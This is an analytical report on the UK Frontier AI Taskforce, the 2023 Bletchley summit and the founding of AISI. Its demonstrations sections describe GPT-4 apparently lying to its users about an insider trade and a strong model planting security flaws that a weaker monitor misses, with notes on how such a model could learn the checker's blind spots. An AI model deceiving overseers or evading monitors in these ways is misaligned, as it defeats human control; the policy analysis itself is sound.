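In the video, Apollo emphasised that the model had deceived its users "on its own, without being instructed to do so" (BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*). That was true. Language models often give false answers by mistake, but the notepad made the demonstration much stronger because Alpha had written there that it would be better not to admit what it had done.

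Apollo had also written a scenario in which a cover-up was the obvious next step. A model trained on human writing has learned from many stories about desperate traders, and may simply have continued this one. If so, the behaviour would still worry a company that had given such a model control of its money, but the lie would be weaker evidence that the model had aims of its own.

Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, described the result more cautiously than the headlines did. He told the BBC that his team had needed to look for a scenario like this, which he found "a little bit soothing", and that models would not behave this way in most situations. He called the deception "more of an accident" than a plot, and thought honesty was harder to train into a model than helpfulness. But he worried that the step from GPT-4 to a model whose deception mattered would not be very big. He had shared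 the result with OpenAI and didn't think it had surprised the company.

Alpha's users had asked it to help the company, and it lied in pursuit of that goal. This was a real failure of control, but a much less alarming one than deceptive alignment, Apollo's speciality, in which a model secretly works against the people who run it.

Newer models have made experiments like this harder to interpret. By 2026 AISI was studying whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, according to The New York Times. If a model suspects that WhiteStone is imaginary, its honesty there is weak evidence of how it would behave at a real company, and so is its dishonesty, since it might think it was playing a game.

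### One model checking another

Redwood Research studied how people might supervise AI systems whose work becomes too advanced for humans to check. One possibility is to have a weaker, more trusted model supervise a stronger one. In a simple simulation, Redwood had a highly capable model write code with deliberate security flaws and a less capable model look for them. The weaker model missed the flaws about half the time.

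If the stronger model tries to insert flaws on ten separate occasions, and the checker has an independent 50% chance of catching it each time, the model has only about a 0.1% chance of escaping detection every time. But a single flaw might be enough to cause a disaster, and the chances won't be independent if the model learns what the checker tends to miss. The false alarm rate also matters, because a checker that objected to everything would catch every flaw but be useless. The AI Safety Institute did not report that rate. It described the experiment as a simple proof of concept and concluded that monitoring powerful systems might become harder as they improved.

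### Unpredictable progress

AISI described the fourth presentation only as a session on the potential for unpredictable advances, and neither the speaker nor the content seems to be public. The roundtable that followed was supposed to discuss new forecasting methods, so a forecasting researcher would most naturally have contributed there, but there is no evidence that one did.

In a speech that day, Hogarth said that computing power had grown by a factor of 10 million in ten years, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*. Seven weeks earlier, he had told the House of Lords committee that the computing power used for a single model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade. He may have been using different measures or starting points, but a tenfold difference matters in an argument that depends on extrapolation. He admitted to the delegates that nobody in the room knew whether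 more computing power would bring new abilities or harms.

### Demonstrations as evidence

A staged scenario can show that a behaviour is possible. One good counterexample is enough to disprove a minister's belief that a commercial chatbot would never lie to its user without instructions. But a staged scenario can't show how often the behaviour happens in ordinary use. Apollo's 70% was the rate in a situation that its researchers had searched for and then built, and most people don't use GPT-4 in situations like that. The AI Safety Institute itself cautioned that the experiment supported no conclusion about how likely such behaviour was in the real world.

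Another weakness was that the work was rushed. Emran Mian, the DSIT official who gave evidence alongside Clifford, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that much of it had not gone through peer review or "the full scientific rigour that we would want". When Dawn Butler, an MP on the committee, asked to see the presentations, even in private, he promised to respond later.

Three months later, the technology secretary wrote to the MPs about AISI's paper on evaluations, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). The next day AISI published the paper, which contained summaries rather than the presentations themselves. It isn't clear whether the letter was a reply to Butler's request.

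AISI keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate its tests. This is a good reason to withhold details about cyberattacks or biology, but not the rest of the results on career advice, which would not help anyone build a weapon. In 2026 The New York Times reported that AISI still shared much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. But AISI has also published more over time, including the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of results from two years of testing.

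AISI replies to these criticisms that the demonstrations were meant to show a broad audience what the systems of the day could do and hint at what might come next, and were never meant to be "robust evaluations research". This is a fair defence of the format, because a minister with ten minutes to spare can't read a technical report and will probably forget a table of scores sooner than a demonstration of an AI trader lying.

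The defence is less convincing given the government's other descriptions of the event. Hogarth told the delegates that the Taskforce was bringing "empiricism and rigour" to the subject, and wrote afterwards that the demonstrations were meant to ground the discussion in evidence. The audience needs to know whether a presentation is a vivid introduction or a rigorous finding. AISI's written summaries are careful about this distinction, but nobody has published what the presenters said in the room.

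### Whether they changed minds

The government told Parliament that the delegates, informed by the demonstrations and a discussion paper, had learned about "the impact and urgency" of the main risks (UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023)). Clifford told the MPs that most observers of the career demonstration felt that developers needed to deal with the problem in the next generation of models. Both the government and Clifford had helped to organise the summit, so they had an interest in presenting it as a success.

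The UK government also published summaries of the roundtables after discussing the summaries with the chairs. The misuse group thought models like GPT-4 made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers. The group on loss of control concluded that current systems were "relatively easily controlled" and generally failed when they had to plan towards a goal over time. It also thought governments might need to restrict or even pause some frontier development while research continued.

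These conclusions are sensible, given that the agent had trouble navigating a web-hosting site. The demonstrations evidently didn't cause a panic, but the experts present could have reached the same views without them.

No delegate seems to have said publicly that a demonstration changed their mind. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, came closest. When asked whether the roundtables had changed her views, she said they had convinced her of the need to regulate as fast as possible, Computer Weekly reported. But her complaint was about the companies, whose accounts of their own safety policies reminded her of children marking their own homework.

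LBC's *AI Safety Summit discussions not focused on killer robots, says Darktrace boss* (2023) reported that Poppy Gustafsson, chief executive of the cybersecurity company Darktrace, had feared the summit would dwell on hypothetical future risks but found the closed discussions more "measured" than she had expected. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* described a polite but fundamental disagreement, through much of the summit, about the nature of the problem. The Taskforce's evidence did not settle that disagreement.

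Hogarth made the boldest claim, writing in February 2024 that the demonstrations and the discussion paper had led to nine companies agreeing to let governments test their next models, and to the decision to turn the Taskforce into a permanent institute. The second claim can't be right if he meant the presentations at Bletchley, because Sunak had announced the institute on 26 October, six days before the delegates saw them. The team's preparations may well have impressed ministers before then.

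## How far the Taskforce shaped the summit's agenda

Sunak announced a summit on the dangers of advanced AI before the Taskforce had a chair, and the government published the summit's objectives three days before it named the Taskforce's advisers. The researchers who came in with Hogarth therefore can't have chosen the summit's subject. They had a better chance of influencing the details, some of which the government didn't publish until October.

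### What was on the agenda

On 4 September, the UK government published five objectives for the summit. Apart from the word "frontier", almost any government worried about AI could have written them. The first two were for participants to reach a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and to agree how countries would keep working together. The next two were to discuss what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer, and where countries could collaborate on research, including evaluations. The last was to show how safe development would let people around the world use AI for good.

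Three weeks later, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) narrowed the summit's focus to two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control. Misuse might involve a model helping someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack. Loss of control might come from advanced systems that people would want to align with their values and intentions. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing international bodies and national policy, but said it did not mean to minimise them.

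The programme went beyond this scope. The UK government planned eight roundtables for the first day. Four covered risks: misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control, and the effects of integrating frontier AI into society, such as election disruption, bias and global inequality. The other four covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. On the second day, Sunak would meet a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Donelan would meet ministers from other countries.

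On the first day, 28 governments, including those of the US and China, also agreed the Bletchley Declaration. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), Clifford told MPs that the declaration covered both catastrophic risks, such as a terrorist getting help to build a bioweapon, and damage to society. He called it the first shared statement of what frontier AI is, which had been contentious. The declaration gave developers of frontier AI a particularly strong responsibility. The governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but they did not promise to pass any particular law.

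### Who drew it up

A summit team in DSIT, separate from the Taskforce, was formally responsible for the agenda, along with two representatives of the prime minister. The UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced* reported on 10 August that Sunak had chosen Clifford and Jonathan Black. Neither was an AI safety researcher. Black had been a deputy national security adviser and the UK's G7 and G20 sherpa, the official who negotiates on a leader's behalf before a summit.

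Outsiders found the arrangements confusing. That same day, the law firm Akin Gump was still asking who in the government was in charge, what the summit was supposed to produce and whether China could take part (*UK "Global AI Summit" Update*, 2023).

No drafts of the agenda seem to be public, so the evidence about who influenced it is mostly dates, official announcements and what the organisers said afterwards.

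### What the dates rule out

| Date (2023) | Event | What the government had said about the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | They discussed risks up to "existential threats" |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit | It would consider AI's risks, "including frontier systems" |
| 18 June | Hogarth becomes chair of the Taskforce | It would cover risk assessment, joint research and shared standards |
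| 10 August | Clifford and Black become the summit representatives | It would focus on frontier systems |
| 4 September | The government publishes the objectives | There were five |
| 7 September | The Taskforce names seven advisers and six partners | Nothing new |
| 25 September | The government publishes the scope | Misuse and loss of control came first |
| 16 October | The government publishes the programme | Societal harms had a roundtable too |
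| 25 October | The government publishes its discussion paper | It covered all these risks |

The UK government had set out much of September's list of five objectives by June. When Sunak announced the summit, the government wanted participants to agree on ways to assess and monitor the most serious risks from AI, and promised a platform for countries to develop a shared approach. Eleven days later, it added joint research and shared safety standards in the press release about Hogarth's appointment. Together, the two announcements covered most of the content of four objectives before Hogarth started work as chair. The fifth, using AI for good, seems much more likely to have come from a minister than from an alignment researcher.

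The focus on frontier AI also came early. The government repeated it on 10 August and again on 24 August, when its announcement *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* gave the venue and dates.

The UK government never named loss of control as a topic in its summit announcements from June to 4 September. The summit's scope document, which the government dates to 25 September, listed it as one of two priorities, 18 days after the Taskforce had named Bengio and Christiano as advisers. If the advisers changed anything in the published agenda, it was most likely the addition of loss of control.

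The timing suggests influence but doesn't prove it. Sunak had discussed existential threats with the company heads in May. In early June Clifford was already warning that, without global regulation, there could be "very powerful" systems that humans would struggle to control (The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023)). The government didn't need Christiano to introduce it to the idea, though he might have helped persuade officials that it deserved as much prominence as cyberattacks.

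Discussions about joining a board also begin before the announcement, so Bengio and Christiano had presumably spoken to Hogarth in August or earlier. Officials were still working on the objectives then, and the two could have made suggestions.

Nitarshan Rajkumar had an even better opportunity to influence the summit, because he had worked in DSIT since April. In the Taskforce's first progress report, Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of the UK's efforts on frontier AI safety. Hogarth didn't say which ones, but the summit could well have been among them. Donelan had recruited Rajkumar before the Taskforce had a chair, though, so this would be one researcher's influence on a ministry rather than the Taskforce's influence on the summit.

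### Clifford's two jobs

Clifford was the most direct link between the two teams. Ministers told the UK Parliament that he had become the Taskforce's vice-chair "to unite the Taskforce's work with preparations for the Summit". A researcher who wanted a subject on the agenda could raise it with Clifford, who could take it to Black and the other governments.

But he had been involved before the researchers were. The Irish Times reported that by 5 June, two days before Sunak announced the summit, he was advising the prime minister on developing the Taskforce. So he helped to shape both projects from near the beginning, and their similar priorities may simply reflect his views.

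The summit may also have shaped the Taskforce, and there is better evidence for this. David Krueger came in to help plan the research programme before the summit. The two largest outside contracts ended within a few days of it, and the results had to fit into ten-minute presentations for ministers, a format that a research team is unlikely to have chosen on its own.

Clifford's views were less apocalyptic than his reputation. His June interview with TalkTV led to headlines about AI killing many humans within two years, but IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister’s adviser warns* reported that he later said they did not reflect his views. He had also called the short-term risks "pretty scary". In November he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he rejected the division between long-term and short-term risks because much more powerful models were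 only about a year away.

### The discussion paper

A week before the summit, the UK government published *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) to give the delegates some common background. According to the paper, its eight-member review panel included two of the Taskforce's advisers, Bengio and Christiano. The other six were Sara Hooker, Arvind Narayanan, William Isaac, Irene Solaiman, Alexander Babuta and John McDermid.

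The reviewers had different concerns about AI. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is well known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Hooker ran a research laboratory at the AI company Cohere. The government said that the reviewers had "only provided comments for consideration" and that the paper did not represent their views. Bengio, Christiano and Narayanan could all suggest changes, but officials did not have to accept them.

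The paper covers more than the summit's formal scope. Its section on societal harms, which comes before those on misuse and loss of control, covers bias, job losses and the spread of false information. The paper also discusses the concentration of market power in a few companies, a danger that The Citizens had accused the AI safety network of neglecting. It describes how people might lose control, either by gradually handing decisions over to misaligned systems or because future systems actively reduce human control.

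The paper's method is still somewhat biased. The UK government acknowledged that some experts thought some of the risks were overstated, but it chose to focus on "evidence for risks". That focus will make the dangers look better supported than the doubts, even if each paragraph is careful.

More of the doubts are in an annex by the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence. Its staff began work in April, about two months before Hogarth arrived, and finished in September after consulting more than 50 experts. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) concludes that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, but that many experts thought it highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, an AI system would have to outpace people's safety measures, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched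 off. The annex also warns that many of the experts predicting that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most tasks, would arrive soon had a commercial interest in it. The annex does not read like the work of officials under the sway of either the companies or the pessimists.

Forecasting research reached the summit mainly through these two papers. The discussion paper uses charts from Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and reports that the computing power used in training had grown 55 million-fold in a decade, a figure between the two that Hogarth gave that autumn. The UK government's science office called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that often overestimates or underestimates the speed of technological progress. The experts it consulted expected an early form of AGI anywhere from 2025 to 2070, or never. Officials did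 not need a forecaster on the Taskforce's board to read this material.

### Demonstrations and visits abroad

The Taskforce's four demonstrations covered the same subjects as the four roundtables on risk. Presumably one list came from the other, or the two teams drew them up together. The government published the roundtable topics two weeks before the Taskforce published its demonstration topics, but Trail of Bits had started work on cyberattacks much earlier, in July.

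In September the government wrote that other forums could best deal with societal harm, but three weeks later it was one of the four subjects on the summit's programme. The Taskforce had been working since early September with the Collective Intelligence Project on tests of AI's social effects. Public evidence doesn't establish what prompted the change. The Taskforce may have helped to widen the agenda, which would be the opposite of what its critics feared. Other governments, or the civil society groups that Donelan had met in late August, may have asked for the change.

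According to the UK government's programme, the Taskforce also had a place in the opening session, alongside countries at the frontier of AI development. That was remarkable for a unit less than five months old, but the agenda was already fixed.

The Frontier AI Taskforce reported that, before the summit, it and the summit team "visited and engaged" with more than 30 countries at ministerial or senior level. The figure combines the work of both teams, "engaged" could mean a phone call, and diplomats do this kind of outreach before any summit. It is weak evidence that the Taskforce shaped the agenda unless we know which meetings its researchers attended and what they said there.

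### Other explanations for the agenda

Sunak's own interest explains a good deal. He met the three company heads on 24 May, discussed AI with the other G7 leaders in Hiroshima the same month, and announced the summit on 7 June. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Sunak had seen that summer as the calm before the storm. Companies were expected to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4, and nobody could predict what they would be able to do. Clifford was Sunak's representative and had good reason to make him look far-sighted, but his account fits the dates and explains the hurry better than anything the Taskforce did.

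The public statement ranking the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war probably mattered less. It came out after Sunak had met the company heads and about a week before he announced the summit, and the UK government cited it in the announcement. A week isn't long to plan a global summit and arrange to announce it during a visit to the White House, so the statement more likely helped Sunak justify a decision he was already close to making. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, became a Taskforce partner three months later, so its clearest contribution to the summit came before the partnership.

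AI companies and researchers close to them supplied some of the summit's vocabulary. In July four AI companies launched an industry body and defined frontier models as large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The UK government's definition is very similar, and the government acknowledged that it had built on definitions used by civil society and companies. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had also promoted the term, and its *Annual Report 2023* links to a paper on "frontier AI regulation".

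Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, dismissed "frontier model" that July as "an undefinable moving-target term" that let existing models escape regulation. This is a fair objection to the companies' wording. The government's definition avoided part of the problem because it included models that "match or exceed" the best of the day, so it covered GPT-4. But it left out the many cheaper and older systems that employers and public bodies were already using.

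The "frontier" vocabulary isn't evidence of the Taskforce's influence, because the government was already writing about "frontier systems" and "frontier AI labs" on 7 June, before the industry body existed and before Hogarth was appointed.

The intelligence agencies are another possible source, and their concerns could easily explain why misuse was on the agenda. In October the government also published a paper on the security risks of generative AI up to 2025, based partly on intelligence assessments. The paper predicted that the technology would make attackers more capable and their attacks more effective, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Hogarth later called publishing previously classified information an "unusual decision".

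The influence of intelligence officers explains less well why loss of control was on the agenda. They knew a lot about hackers and terrorists but had no special knowledge of whether future models might escape human control. That concern must have come from AI researchers and company executives. The Taskforce was one way for them to reach ministers, along with the Downing Street meeting, the public statement and Rajkumar's position in DSIT.

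### Where the international report came from

The summit's most lasting product may be the survey now called the *International AI Safety Report*. On the second day, the countries at Bletchley agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. China took part in that session and supported the report. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited the writers to summarising existing research, without producing new material or recommending policies.

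Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, had inspired the idea, though he was careful about the comparison. Governments would nominate experts, mostly academics outside government, so that countries without an AI industry could participate on equal terms.

The government commissioned Bengio to chair it. Clifford counted persuading him as an achievement for the UK, but by then Bengio had been on the Taskforce's board for eight weeks and had reviewed the government's discussion paper, a smaller exercise of much the same kind. This is the summit result most clearly connected to a Taskforce adviser.

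Even here the Taskforce may not have been essential. Bengio had won the Turing Award and sat on the UN's scientific advisory board, so he would have been near the top of any government's list of possible chairs. It is also not publicly known who first proposed the report. His place on the Taskforce's board probably made it quicker to ask him, which helped because time was so short.

### The dispute over present and future harms

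Non-profits and trade unions criticised the summit's guest list in an open letter to Sunak on 30 October. The Open Rights Group, Connected by Data and the Trades Union Congress coordinated the letter, according to Allen & Overy's *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*. The UK government had planned for around 100 participants, and about 150 came. At such a small event, choosing whom to invite also meant choosing which problems they would discuss.

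The government's consultation had a similar weakness. The government arranged four official events with outside bodies and promised that the results would "feed directly into the summit planning". The first took place on 11 October, more than a month after the government published the objectives. The last two, with the trade association techUK and the Royal Society, came after it published the programme. People at those events could influence what delegates said at Bletchley, but they had little chance to change the agenda. The government nevertheless wrote afterwards that the views it had gathered "helped shape the conversation".

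The critics could also have used the government's timetable against it. Ministers justified the summit's narrow scope partly by saying that the white paper on AI regulation would deal with bias and other social harms domestically. But on 19 September they told the UK Parliament that they would delay their response to the white paper consultation so that it could take account of the summit. The government had therefore left these harms to a process that it was delaying for a summit with a different focus.

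Defenders of the agenda can point out that the summit did discuss present harms, contrary to press reports of a meeting obsessed with doom. A roundtable and a demonstration covered these harms, and the declaration mentioned them. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) also records that participants wanted current risks tackled with the same energy as frontier risks.

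They also argue that a narrow scope made agreement possible. The US and China disagree about a great deal, but neither wants terrorists to have better weapons. Military uses of AI, where the two countries are rivals, were not a main subject on either day, according to the UK government. This probably made it easier for China to attend and for the Americans to meet with its representatives.

It explains the signatures less well, because the declaration was broader than the summit's scope. Clifford gave a simpler reason when he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the organisers "had to keep the declaration relatively high-level". A general text is easier to sign than a specific one. Participants disagreed once the discussion became more detailed, particularly over whether developers should release powerful models for anyone to download and alter. The roundtable on unpredictable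 advances noted that nobody can withdraw such a model after its release, but also recognised the benefits for research and transparency (UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs’ summaries, 1 November*).

Participants went beyond the published agenda and raised stronger measures than the government had proposed. Some suggested that governments might in certain circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. Others wanted an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure, or government testing while a model was still in training. The UK government listed these ideas for later summits without saying who had proposed them, so it is unclear whether they came from the Taskforce's advisers.

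The delegates did not agree on which risks should come first. The UK Parliament heard a week later that the delegates had expressed "a range of views" and had accepted that work on frontier risks did not exclude work on existing harms. Hardly anyone in the dispute had denied this, and critics had complained instead about which harms got the prime minister's time.

The emphasis changed when other countries hosted the summit. France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. Many of the same companies and scientists were still involved, which suggests that the host government has more control over a summit's subject than its expert advisers do.

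## From Taskforce to institute: how the testing mandate was written

On 2 November 2023, the day after the demonstrations at Bletchley, DSIT published the paper that turned the Taskforce into a permanent institute. The delegates' reactions to the demonstrations came too late to affect the paper, but the Taskforce and its partners had been working since the summer, and someone had to choose which of their subjects the institute would keep testing. No drafts seem to be public, so the best evidence of the researchers' influence is how closely the paper's wording matches their work.

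### A mission to reduce surprise

DSIT gave AISI the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. This is an odd goal for a safety body, because AISI could in principle fulfil it without preventing a disaster it had foreseen.

The goal of minimising surprise made more sense for an institute that would have no power to prevent anything, since ministers can't act on a danger they don't know about. But DSIT didn't define surprise or propose a way to measure it. For example, AISI could have published forecasts of what the next year's models would do and checked them afterwards.

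The mission is close to the subject of the Taskforce's fourth demonstration, unpredictable progress. But it also fits Sunak's own worry about the models due in 2024, so it may not have come from the researchers.

### The three functions

AISI's main function was to evaluate advanced AI systems, including those that anyone can download. It would also do "foundational" research and help governments, companies and scientists exchange information.

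AISI's research was to include tools for governing AI, such as ways to check training data for bias. It was also to cover evaluation methods, because testers can underestimate what a model can do. DSIT also wanted AISI to study safer systems where companies were doing too little. Its examples included the effects of training a model on AI-generated data and ways to keep personalised assistants from trapping people in filter bubbles.

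An alignment researcher would probably have written a different list. DSIT's examples include nothing on giving a model the goals its developers intend, or on how people might supervise a system more capable than they are, although Redwood had just presented the supervision problem at the summit. These omissions would be strange if alignment researchers had controlled the drafting of AISI's mandate. They gained influence later. In February 2024, Hogarth announced Geoffrey Irving as research director. Irving is best known for "debate", a proposed way of aligning superhuman systems by having them argue in front of a human judge.

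DSIT thought AISI could act as a trusted intermediary for exchanging information between AI companies, because competition law and trade secrets can limit what they tell one another. For instance, if one developer discovered an attack that also worked on its rivals' models, AISI could warn the rivals. DSIT also considered creating a channel for academics and the public to report harms, and another for companies to disclose information to public safety bodies. It compared these ideas with established practice in nuclear power and food safety, but AISI's channels would be voluntary.

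Progress on reporting has been slow. Nearly three years later, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office was still promising to look at how to identify and report near misses.

### The limits

DSIT wrote that AISI would not be a regulator, designate any system as "safe" or be responsible for decisions to release a model. Because AISI would not call any system safe, no company could use such a verdict in its advertising.

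Leaving release decisions to the companies had more serious consequences. If AISI found on Monday that a model due out on Friday would give a novice real help with a biological weapon, it could tell the developer and ministers, but under the arrangement DSIT described, the developer could still release the model as planned.

By February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (AISI) was describing itself as "a secondary check", and it gave developers feedback without guaranteeing its accuracy. These were honest disclaimers for a young science, but they fit awkwardly with Sunak's complaint about companies marking their own homework. AISI could assess the companies' models too, but the companies didn't have to accept its assessments.

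AISI did not automatically inherit access to the models either. The companies had promised it to the Taskforce in June, and DSIT wrote only that it would "seek" the same access for the institute.

### Priorities, partners and staff

DSIT listed four areas that AISI's early evaluations would probably cover. The Taskforce had done some work in all four, but each probably had other sources too.

| Priority in November 2023 | Work shown or done for the summit | Partners, staff and advisers | Other likely sources |
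|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Stages of a cyberattack, microbiology questions | Trail of Bits, Gryphon, Faculty, Taskforce staff | Intelligence and security agencies |
| Societal impacts | Biased career advice, stereotyped images | Taskforce staff, Collective Intelligence Project, Rumman Chowdhury | British research institutes, critics of the summit |
| System safety and security | Getting past safeguards | Faculty, Advai, Taskforce staff | Security agencies, the companies' own testing |
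| Loss of control | Attempted password theft, the lying trader, one model checking another | ARC Evals, Apollo, Redwood, David Krueger, Paul Christiano, Yoshua Bengio | AI companies' policies, wider alignment research |

The mandate matches outside researchers' work most closely on loss of control, where DSIT wanted tests for deception, autonomous replication and adapting to human intervention. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 for replication before the Taskforce existed, and Apollo specialised in studying deception. The phrase "autonomously replicate" probably reached the government paper through civil servants' contact with people who studied it.

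Officials could also have taken the idea from AI companies, which were already using it. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that linked its precautions to tests for catastrophic misuse and autonomous abilities. But ARC Evals, a Taskforce partner, had advised on that policy, so an official who borrowed the idea from Anthropic would have been borrowing partly from ARC Evals. The paper also covers systems that could help create more powerful ones, a danger that none of the known demonstrations addressed. That danger was familiar in alignment research, and any of the staff, advisers or companies might have suggested including it.

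The Taskforce's partners did far more work on dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that can be used for good or harm, but that work is weaker evidence of their influence. Any intelligence agency would have put cyberattacks and biological weapons on the list. DSIT promised to draw on the defence and national security community, which already knew hacking was dangerous without advice from Trail of Bits. The partners are more likely to have affected how AISI measured the danger, for example by dividing an attack into tasks and scoring a model on each.

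On system safety and security, DSIT's interest in how attackers get past safeguards matches Faculty's work. DSIT also mentioned poorly protected model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. Theft of weights is a natural worry for a security agency, but no known demonstration covered it.

The link is weakest on societal impacts. DSIT's list included privacy, psychological effects, manipulation, democracy and systemic discrimination, but the published demonstrations dealt only with bias. DSIT said it would build on the work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, among others. Politics may also have mattered, since critics had complained throughout October that the government was ignoring present harms. Markson reported that the government promised in its launch statement to explore "all the risks,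 from social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of control.

### The list narrows

AISI published a revised list in February 2024, covering misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. The descriptions of these areas had changed more than the headings.

Under misuse, AISI would focus on chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and it no longer listed large-scale disinformation campaigns. "Loss of control" became "autonomous systems", a less alarming name for much the same tests. The section on societal impacts no longer named bias, privacy or discrimination.

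AISI was still interested in bias. The same paper described the career advice experiment in detail and promised more evaluations of societal impacts. But these would focus particularly on how AI affects people's psychology and beliefs, which suited Chris Summerfield's background.

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) said it had chosen its list by consulting industry and academia and picking significant, plausible risks for which it had the right staff or could find a partner that did. This is the best evidence that the Taskforce's recruitment shaped the mandate. A unit with staff who can test AI agents is likely to test them, and if the Taskforce had hired more specialists in discrimination, AISI would probably have had a different list. The consultation also gave AI companies a chance to influence which dangers AISI would look for in their products.

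AISI's planned methods came from the Taskforce's work even more clearly than its subjects did. AISI proposed automated question sets, like the microbiology test, and expert attacks on a model's safeguards, like those by Faculty. Its tests of agents followed those of ARC Evals. It also planned to compare what people could do with a model and with a search engine. Faculty's first contract concerned the same question, but the Taskforce had not published a proper trial.

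AISI could not test every model, so it chose which to test based on how dangerous they were likely to be, using rough signs such as how much computing power was used to train them and how many people would be able to use them.

### The AI Security Institute

Labour won the election of July 2024 and kept the institute. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to Chi Onwurah's committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

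Eight months later, a peer asked whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions. The reply, *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025), summarised the institute's work.

| November 2023 | February 2024 | Lloyd's summary, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Misuse | Cyber and chemical-biological risks |
| Cybercrime, as part of dual-use capabilities | Cyberattacks, as part of misuse | Criminal misuse |
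| Societal impacts, including bias | Societal impacts, without naming bias | Not mentioned |
| System safety and security | Safeguards | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems | Risks from autonomous systems |

Lloyd was giving examples, so the gaps in the last column don't prove that any work stopped. After the renaming, AISI continued to attack models' safeguards and published its large study of chatbots and political opinions.

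Dropping bias was a real change from 2023, but the institute had begun it a year earlier, under the previous government, by leaving the word out of its list. Freedom of speech is a stranger case, because DSIT's founding list never mentioned it. Ministers may have wanted to reassure people, particularly in the United States, who suspected that AI safety was a cover for censorship.

Crime wasn't entirely new either, since the 2023 list had included "cyber-criminality", though not fraud or child sexual abuse. Both are present harms with identifiable victims, which makes it harder to argue that the renamed institute cared only about distant catastrophes.

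The new name also changed the meaning of "security". In the founding paper, "AI security" meant protecting AI systems from attackers, while "AI safety" meant preventing deliberate or accidental harm from AI. By those definitions, a terrorist using a chatbot to design a weapon and a model escaping its operators' control were both safety problems, and most of the AI Security Institute's work is still safety work.

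Defenders of the change could say that AISI can't do everything and that the law already covers bias. Lloyd pointed out that equality legislation and existing regulators apply to AI. An employer who uses a biased system to reject applicants can break the law whether or not AISI has tested the model.

This is a good argument if the regulators can do the job. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warned that many of them lack the resources, powers and technical expertise, leaving concerns about biased algorithms unaddressed. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also listed the difficulty of identifying what caused a harm as a problem with existing protections. A rejected applicant, for example, may never learn that a model was involved. Regulators might at least have used AISI's results to decide where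 to investigate.

Lord Chris Holmes, who has campaigned for an AI law, objected more briefly, calling the renaming "not helpful" in a passage on declining public trust in his *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026). He has a point, since a name that evokes intelligence agencies may not reassure people worried about how their employer uses AI.

The parts of the Taskforce's programme that survived every revision interested the security agencies, the alignment researchers or both. Two governments kept weapons, hacking and autonomous systems in the programme and continued to rely on companies' consent, as the Taskforce had.

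### The decision not to give AISI powers

DSIT's original reason for creating AISI without legal powers was that governments had to understand AI before they could regulate it well. This argument was persuasive in November 2023, when the Taskforce was less than a year old and few people knew how to test a model. But it was an argument for waiting, and it would weaken as AISI learned more.

In February 2024 the government responded to its white paper consultation without promising a law, and critics thought it had already waited too long. One told PoliticsHome that the approach was "reliant on the goodwill of AI companies" and that passing legislation would take at least a year. If ministers waited until a company stopped cooperating, they would have no powers while the law was being passed, when they would need them most.

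Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that year made a similar commitment. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that the government had not introduced such a law by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it.

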